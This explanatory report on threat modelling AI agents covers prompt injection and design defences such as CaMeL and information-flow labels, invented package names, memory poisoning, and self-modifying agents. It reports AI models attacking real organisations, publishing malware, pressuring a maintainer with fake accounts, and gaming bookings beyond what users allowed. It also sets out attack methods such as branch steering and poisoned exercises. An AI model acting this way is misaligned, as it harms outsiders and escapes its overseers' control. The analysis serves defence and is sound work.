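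A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

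The code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but it could not specify which to use for a particular file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. Customers give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer with no right to change the billing file has no capability for that file to give.

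The procurement agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its payment requests carry the employer's authority even when a supplier's email has prompted them, and the financial system receives valid credentials. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right capability. A language model produces a payment request from everything in its context, and no part of the model handles only the employer's instructions.

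David C concludes that designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but should plan for residual risk. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use of a language model. He reasons from how models work rather than from an experiment, and says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Falling attack rates are consistent with his view, since he expects defenders to be able to reduce the risk.

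### Rebuilding the separation outside the model

Hardy's remedy can still work in the ordinary software around a model. In 2023 Willison proposed a design with two models, now known as the dual LLM (large language model) pattern. A planning model has access to tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a reading model that has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose an employee asks an agent of this type to pay Acme's latest invoice. The planning model sees only the request and a list of tools, and writes a short program such as this one:

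```
email   = latest_email(sender = "Acme")
amount  = ask_reader("What amount is due?", email)
account = supplier_records("Acme").bank_account
pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional deterministic software, then runs the program. At the second line, it passes the email to the reading model, which returns a number. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may see it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

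Suppose that Acme's email contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account and delete the email. The instruction may well fool the reading model, but the most that model can do is return a wrong amount. The program has no line that deletes email, and it takes the account number from the company's own records.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control flow integrity. Untrusted text cannot add an action to the program, reorder its actions or rewrite its conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover the values the program uses. If the contract price is $900 but the invoice is for $9,000, the program will pay $9,000 unless a policy compares the two figures.

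Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, the framework from NIST's hijacking study, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. There were no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

CaMeL's tracking of secrets has gaps. Its developers demonstrated two ways to leak information past it, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe two leaks of their own:

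- CaMeL labels a variable as secret when the program changes it because of a secret, so a program can leak information by leaving a variable alone. If a variable keeps its original value only when a customer's balance is above some threshold, anyone who sees that value learns something about the balance, but CaMeL still treats the value as public.
- The loop that retries a program after the policy blocks it lies outside the part of CaMeL that tracks secrets. Whether an attempt was blocked reveals one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

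*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly concludes that labels that track data but ignore a program's branches are not enough for every plan.

Programmers can close such gaps. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used the proof checker Lean to verify that its labels limit the flow of information in every program written in it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score, so on these tasks the checks, which stop bad values, reduced task completion far more than separating the two models did.

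### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of the stricter designs in a family that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what a more limited agent could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

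| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a listed action chosen wrongly, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change the content of those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
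| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Supply false values |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Supply false values |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its final reply | Distort the earlier step, such as a search |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these patterns to ten applications, one of which closely resembles David C's recruitment system. In their map-reduce design, an isolated model reads each CV and either fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or scores the CV. Another step then ranks the candidates. An instruction hidden in one CV to reject all former employees of a certain company now has no effect, because the model that reads it has no access to the other CVs.

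But David C's candidate wanted to be approved, not to harm rivals, and could still succeed, because the hidden text can make the isolated model report 20 years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, and point out that a candidate could get the same result by sending a particularly good-looking CV. This reply is reasonable if the model only records what candidates claim, since employers have always had to check CVs, but it is less convincing if the hidden text makes the model report something the visible CV doesn't claim.

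Their office assistant has the same limitation. When a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant commits to a plan to read the calendar and email the result to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot redirect the email or add another action, but it can rewrite the message sent to the boss in the user's name.

### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo probably overstates how useful it would be in open-ended work, because its planner must choose its steps before reading anything. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands.

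CaMeL completed none of these tasks and no attack on it succeeded, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), which cites their results. This doesn't show that CaMeL can stay secure while doing useful work. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. In contrast, *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) attributes CaMeL's failure to complete any tasks to its structure, which cannot handle tasks that develop over several turns. The paper presents a rival system, GAAP, which can plan in several rounds and completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent. But the evaluation assumed that the user approved every disclosure of private data. Real users may refuse some requests, which would reduce the number of tasks completed, or approve harmful ones.

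Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to plan for. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write a complete set of branches in advance, covering events such as a cookie banner that might appear. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. They report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% with a single attempt.

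The same researchers then attacked their own design by making an advertisement look like a cookie banner. The plan already included a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The attacker added no instruction to the plan and only had to supply false data to a check the plan already contained.

Better engineering recovers some of the lost usefulness. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) lets the planner see the screen, but only the regions that its rules identify as trusted. If the rules fail to recognise a harmless region, the agent loses information, but an attacker gains nothing. *ROPE* (2026) keeps untrusted values out of particular tool inputs, which could include the account number for a payment. Such gains seem to be limited, though. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement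 for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents and tools affects the usefulness lost to security, and concluded that rearranging them can recover only part of it.

### What companies have deployed

Some of these ideas have reached commercial software. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental feature for developers, based on the research in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The feature labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before a tool runs.

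In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports for a public software project. One report contains a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a comment. Even if the model follows this message and reads the file, the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, because the file's contents are labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public material. This confidentiality rule alone would not stop the attacker from dictating a misleading comment containing only public information.

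The same labels can prevent leaks when there is no attacker. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a user called Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarter's sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

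These guarantees depend on correct labels. Microsoft's developer framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which is the unsafe default. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service labels content from private projects as trusted, so a stranger's text would presumably become trusted if an employee pasted it into a private project. Most of these designs also trust whatever the user types, so an attacker's text becomes trusted if the user pastes it into a request.

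OpenAI chose the simpler approach of removing the tools an attacker would need. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that disables some features completely and restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request can carry a user's secrets to an attacker. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI Help* that the company began offering the setting to personal accounts in June. He quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

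### A line inside the circle

The dual LLM design adds the boundary that was missing from the procurement agent's circle. It replaces the circle with a planner, a reader and an interpreter, with a dotted line around the reader, so an analyst can ask the usual questions about what crosses that line. The assumption that designers can keep instructions apart from data fails for current language models, but it can still hold for the system as a whole. Most agents lack this separation, so the assumption fails for both the model and the system.

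Even a system that separates instructions from data well keeps its guarantee only while the user, not the incoming text, decides what should happen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an office assistant asked to reply to an email "with the information the sender is requesting". The sender's words determine which files the assistant searches and what it sends back, so the data does contain the instruction. Designers usually ask the user to approve the action, but Narisetty and colleagues object that this lets attackers deceive the user and wears down the user's attention. They call tasks like this one the deepest open problem in the area. A procurement agent can avoid the problem if it pays known suppliers on agreed terms, but not if it is told to handle whatever suppliers ask for.

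## What if an AI system claims knowledge or permission it does not have?

The procurement agent can do damage even when no supplier tries to deceive it. It might tell the finance department that a contract allows a price increase when it does not. Or it might treat an instruction to keep deliveries on time as permission to sign with a new supplier. Neither failure fits the assumption that authority comes only from granted permissions.

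"Hallucinated authority" has no standard definition. Here it means knowledge or permission that an AI system claims or acts on but does not have, and that people or programs accept. The definition includes acceptance because a false answer that everyone ignores does no harm. An AI system can produce false content that someone relies on, or an agent can act on permission that nobody gave it. These two failures need rather different defences.

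### False content that people accept

A hallucination is a plausible but false output that a model presents as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy* notes that hallucinations can occur without anyone intending to deceive, so an analyst who looks for a deceiver may not find one.

The best-known legal case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest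 and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and at that date it may not have been a language model. The reasoning still matters to threat modellers. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so the chatbot's answer carried the airline's authority even though nobody at the airline had approved it.

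Lawyers have relied on cases that a model invented and cited them in court filings. A public database of court decisions about such filings, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. That count is now a year old and covers only the filings that a court or an opponent noticed.

### Invented packages

False content can also pass straight into other software. Most programs use packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the name the model made up, and a developer who follows the model's suggestion can end up installing it, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

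In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages each sample needed against lists from the two languages' registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

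Many of these invented names recurred. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Always choosing the most likely token would therefore not remove the problem. Repetition helps an attacker, who needs to know in advance which names a model will suggest.

That study tested models chosen in January 2024, which are now very old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The open-weight DeepSeek model did about as well as the commercial models, so the large gap of 2024 had closed, but the best new model only matched the best old one. Between 22 and 34 of every 1,000 answers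 contained at least one invented package name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of answers containing one, largely because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an invented package. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher because they relied on outdated registry lists and counted some correct code as wrong, such as programs that refer to the package PyYAML as "yaml", as Python requires. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a much higher average for Python, 24.7% across eight models, which would have been 32.3% if the researchers had mistaken Python's built-in modules for missing packages. None of these studies covers the newest flagship models, so they don't establish a single current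 rate.

Confirmed attacks are much rarer than invented package names. Churilov found that someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. A list of names accidentally became public during that time, but the names on it were registered no faster than the others. One name acquired a malicious package after the tests. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries removed. This is evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that any attacker got the idea from a model. A model might equally have learned a name from old code or news reports that mentioned the malware. The clearest demonstration came from a researcher, Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it and built it into other software, according to Spracklen and colleagues.

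These attacks may not stay rare, because they are cheap. Churilov estimates that collecting invented package names on this scale costs about $1,160. All five models produced 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of several AI companies. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns about coding agents that install packages themselves, without a developer who might notice an unfamiliar name.

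### Permission nobody gave

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Its user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved either step. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate cited the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The agent was not a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, because nobody tricked it.

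The user's intention is fairly easy to guess here, and the harm was small. Anthropic described more serious cases from its own tests in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), and added a fourth in a longer assessment that September. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

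Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mainly to a misunderstanding, because the models often wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation. In September, it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what a model believed from what the model wrote. Its revised explanation is that the models had two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even though this could do harm.

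Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but was wrong about having permission to attack it. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the exercise network could reach it. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

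Claude Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. It published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside computers installed. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that inspect new packages. The model then used a leaked login to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it mostly described its surroundings as simulated. But when the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the incident.

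Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not clearly change what it did. When a line stated outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

### What happened when researchers said the target was real

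The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, when it was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

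The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated person. To test how it would act when given evidence to the contrary, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its full history with a summary to save space in its context. The researchers edited this summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, while software simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

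With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Correcting the model's mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated did not reduce the attacks, so that belief can't be the whole explanation. The explicit ban had a large effect, so the model was responding to what the summary said about permission. But the ban still failed 12% of the time, which makes it a weak safeguard against an attack on a stranger.

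The results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that one blunt statement about a live server stopped the original upload every time. The incidents differed, but the correction's position in the context may also matter. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. AISI's corrections were in a summary of earlier work, where they would have been less prominent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would more often put scope limits in the system or user prompt.

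The problem extends beyond one model. In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so the researchers can't tell how much of their lower rates is due to better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

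When Mythos 5 held back from an attack, it usually cited a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. A threat modeller should treat these cases differently, because a more capable model may overcome the obstacle.

### What STRIDE finds

STRIDE describes many of these harms quite well from the victim's side, but it works less well on the diagram drawn by the organisation that runs the AI system.

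| Case | Where STRIDE fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | Elevation of privilege, once an attacker's code runs on a developer's computer | The package impersonates no real one, and nobody has altered the model's answer |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Repudiation, loosely, since the airline tried to disown the answer | The chatbot was genuine, and answering questions was its job |
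| Gym booking | Tampering with the waiting list, and denial of service to the customer removed from it | On the user's diagram, the agent is the user's own program |
| Anthropic and AISI tests | Spoofing and elevation of privilege against the outside organisations | On the tester's diagram, the intruder is the system under test |

For the gym, the agent was an outsider that got past weak controls, and a conventional review of the booking system might have found the weakness. The user's diagram would show a data flow between the agent and the gym's website. An analyst reviewing it would ask whether someone could tamper with the agent or read its traffic, and the answer to both questions could be no.

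This is partly a fault in how people use the checklist. An analyst using STRIDE can put a trust boundary around the agent and ask what it might do to everyone else, as a bank does with its own employees. Kohnfelder and Garg would probably have approved, since they included administrators who misuse legitimate powers. With that boundary in place, elevation of privilege becomes a reasonable heading for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

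This repair does not work for the Air Canada case. The chatbot only answered questions about fares, which it had permission to do. An analyst using STRIDE asks who may change or read a piece of information, but Moffatt's problem was that the information was false. The analyst could stretch "tampering" to cover any false statement, but the category would then no longer identify a cause or a remedy. Whether customers rely too much on such answers is a separate question that concerns people as well as software.

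### Checks outside the model

Defenders of established practice can fairly reply that much of this is avoidable if ordinary software checks the model's claims about what exists or what it may do before they take effect. For packages, that means checking names against a list. *PackMonitor* aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring them as the model writes, and a company can also restrict its developers and agents to packages that its security team has approved.

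Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking a package name against the public registry fails to catch a hallucination once an attacker has registered that name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) avoids this problem because its definition of package hallucination also counts any package first registered after the model's training data ends, which the model can't have learned about.

An approved list blocks the attacker's package even after registration, because no one at the company has approved it. It also blocks useful new packages until someone reviews them, and it cannot stop the model from choosing an approved package that is wrong for the job. Registries provide some protection too, by refusing certain names. But according to Churilov's count before the corrections, an outsider could still register 53 of the 127 names that all five models had invented.

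A law firm's software can similarly look up every cited case in a legal database and catch the ones that don't exist, but it will pass a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument. There is usually no complete list of true statements about company policy to check a chatbot's answers against. The airline could have had its chatbot answer refund questions only with approved text, but more questions would have gone unanswered.

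For agents, the corresponding check is whether each action is authorised. The gym's server could have refused to accept early bookings or let one customer remove another. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that people review and approve what agents do, particularly when it may affect other users. This would have helped if the user had seen that another customer would lose a place, but not if they had seen only a request to confirm a booking.

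Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Neither measure requires finding out what a model believes. This is a considerable advantage, because both organisations took a long time to investigate that question.

Checks that use another AI model are less dependable, especially if they rely on the first model's explanation. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that screen its coding agent's actions would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment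 was simulated.

Even a deterministic check can enforce only the permissions someone has written down. None of the four prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were in scope, so the testers would have had to decide that before any software could enforce it. The assumption about authority is still a sound rule for designing the software around a model, but harm can occur without anyone breaking a permission. Suppose the procurement agent is allowed to sign contracts worth up to $5,000, and it signs one for $4,000 with a new supplier because the current supplier's delivery is late. Its login is valid and the amount is within the limit, so the authorisation check passes, even if its manager never wanted a second supplier.

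## What changes when the system can alter itself?

Suppose the new supplier delivers on time and the manager thanks the procurement agent. An agent with memory may record that signing a contract quickly is a good response to a late delivery, and sign another one next month. Analysts normally revisit their threat-model diagram when someone releases a new version or changes a permission, and neither has happened here.

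### Five kinds of change

A self-modifying system changes its own memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights while in use. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model scores each possible next token.) Programs that rewrite themselves are rare. Commercial products change mostly through memory and through providers replacing their models. A replacement can make an old analysis just as unreliable as self-modification can.

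| What changes | How it happens | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces it | Routine |
| Memory | The agent, or a program that watches it, saves facts and preferences for later sessions | Common, for example in ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Instructions and tools | The agent edits the files that tell it how to work, or writes tools to reuse | Available in some agents, such as the personal assistant OpenClaw |
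| Code | The agent rewrites the program that runs it | Mainly research |
| Weights | The model trains on its own experience | Mainly research |

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) reports that designs that change an agent's files but not its weights have become popular, especially with developers who access a model through its provider and can't alter it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested three research agents that rewrite themselves more deeply, and they know of nobody who uses them to write production software. The closest commercial case they mention is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes much of its own later versions. People review that code, so it is closer to an ordinary software release.

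### False memories

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store a false fact or instruction that affects its later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user likes outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that believes the email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

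For the attack to work, the agent has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each step on six models that were current in the spring of 2026. They hid the attack in documents such as news articles and legal filings. These were the results when the false memory was meant to change an agent's actions:

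- GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%, when each model managed its own memory.
- If a later task concerned a related subject, the program that selects relevant memories retrieved it 94% to 98% of the time.
- Once it was in the context, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. The 60% was Sonnet 4.6.

Sonnet's protection therefore came mostly from not storing the memory, and defenders probably have most to gain by controlling what an agent stores. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 planted the memory on each site. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that the attack can work on real products but not how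 often it would.

Instructing models not to store memories from documents protected some much more than others. The best-tuned instruction stopped every attempt to plant a false preference in Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Kimi K2.6, it cut the attacks' success rate to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to the defence brought the rate back up to 64.6%.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on the design of its memory. When Yang and colleagues planted one poisoned tool result in long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, all five memory systems they compared were susceptible, though to very different degrees. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that usefulness conflicts with security, because storing and recalling information freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. A procurement agent reads a great deal of text from tools and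 other agents, which corrupted behaviour more often than text from users did in *MemPoison*'s (2026) tests of ten agents.

Companies have already tried this on each other's customers. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in emailed links, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were legitimate businesses. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. Its hypothetical example is a finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later signs a contract worth millions with the vendor the assistant recommends.

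An analyst using STRIDE could find this threat by drawing the agent's memory as a data store and asking who might tamper with it. An access check would still miss the attack, because the agent itself writes the false entry and has permission to do so.

### Drift without an attacker

Agents can also become less safe through ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B save lessons from its past tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%.

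In another experiment, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds of simulated conversation. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds produce high ratings. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply. Models trained on their own generated data got worse gradually, so a periodic review would probably catch that decline sooner than it would catch a sudden change in memory.

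These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Das and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, as personal assistants that could edit their instructions, memory procedures or tools. They compared each assistant with an otherwise identical one that could not change itself. The self-modifying assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed ones, but they failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the fixed ones failed none.

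That zero is partly due to the method, because the researchers searched for tests that the fixed assistant passed and the changed one failed. A fairer comparison includes every test they tried during the search. The self-modifying assistants failed 1,105 of those 3,435 tests (32%), and the fixed ones failed 833 (24%). These aren't failure rates for normal use, since the researchers were looking for failures, but they are good evidence that the changes did some harm.

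The harmful edits had usually solved a real problem. One assistant wrote itself a tool that removed sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught 71% of harmful outputs overall, but only 55% when the fault lay in a tool. An assistant's reasoning about a task can look harmless even when the tool it then calls leaks sensitive details.

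### Thompson's compiler

People worried about programs that build their own successors long before language models existed. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), starts from the fact that programmers write the C compiler in C. They use the old compiler to compile the new one, which can inherit behavior that no longer appears in its source code.

Thompson gives a harmless example. To teach the compiler that the symbol `\v` means character number 11, a programmer writes the number 11 into the source once and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number with `\v` itself, because the working compiler already knows what it means. A hostile programmer can use the same trick:

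1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change so that, whenever it compiles its own source code, it adds both changes.
3. Compile and install this version, then delete both changes from the source.

Anyone who inspects the source will now find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the installed compiler will put the secret password back. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A threat modeller therefore can't tell what a finished program will do from its source code version alone, because the program's behaviour also depends on the tool that built it.

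In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler described a way to check a compiler for tampering. He compiled the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, used the result to compile the source again, and checked whether the output matched the suspect compiler bit for bit. The comparison relies on compilers producing the same output from the same input. Two AI coding agents would usually write different code even if nobody had tampered with either, so the check has no direct equivalent for them.

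### Poisoning an agent's exercises

Roesner and Kohno's September 2026 paper replaces Thompson's compiler with a coding agent that improves itself. The agent attempts a benchmark, a set of programming exercises with automatic scoring. It then studies its failures, changes itself and tries again. The attackers only supply the exercises, for example by publishing a benchmark that someone else adopts. They can't tamper with the agent or its model directly.

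Researchers tested the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which writes new tools for itself, and two agents that mainly rewrite their own instructions, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. They gave each agent poisoned exercises that it could pass only by switching off a standard check that a website is genuine. After several rounds of self-improvement, they gave the agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which the check should have stayed on.

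| Agent | Model | Insecure answers after poisoned exercises |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, with a modified prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, with a modified prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, with a modified prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in the only run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

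Agents that trained on a harmless version of the exercises gave no insecure answers. Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in one agent, but the attack succeeded completely against it in the other two, so testing the model alone would not have shown whether the whole system was safe.

The DGM results overstate what an attacker could do, because the researchers had to rewrite the prompt that guides the system's improvements. The original prompt discourages changes that help only with particular exercises. Its developers intended this to improve general performance, but it happened to provide some security too. The researchers also started with five kinds of flaw, and only this one worked well, although they later had partial success with two others. They poisoned every exercise in the set and don't know whether a few bad exercises among many good ones would have the same effect.

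Once an agent had learned the insecure habit, neither more practice on harmless exercises nor a general security benchmark removed it. New exercises that specifically penalised the habit removed the bad instruction from Hyperagents. After the same exercises, SICA kept a milder version but answered every test task securely, and DGM still gave eight insecure answers out of 30. An operator who doesn't know what the poison was could not write such exercises.

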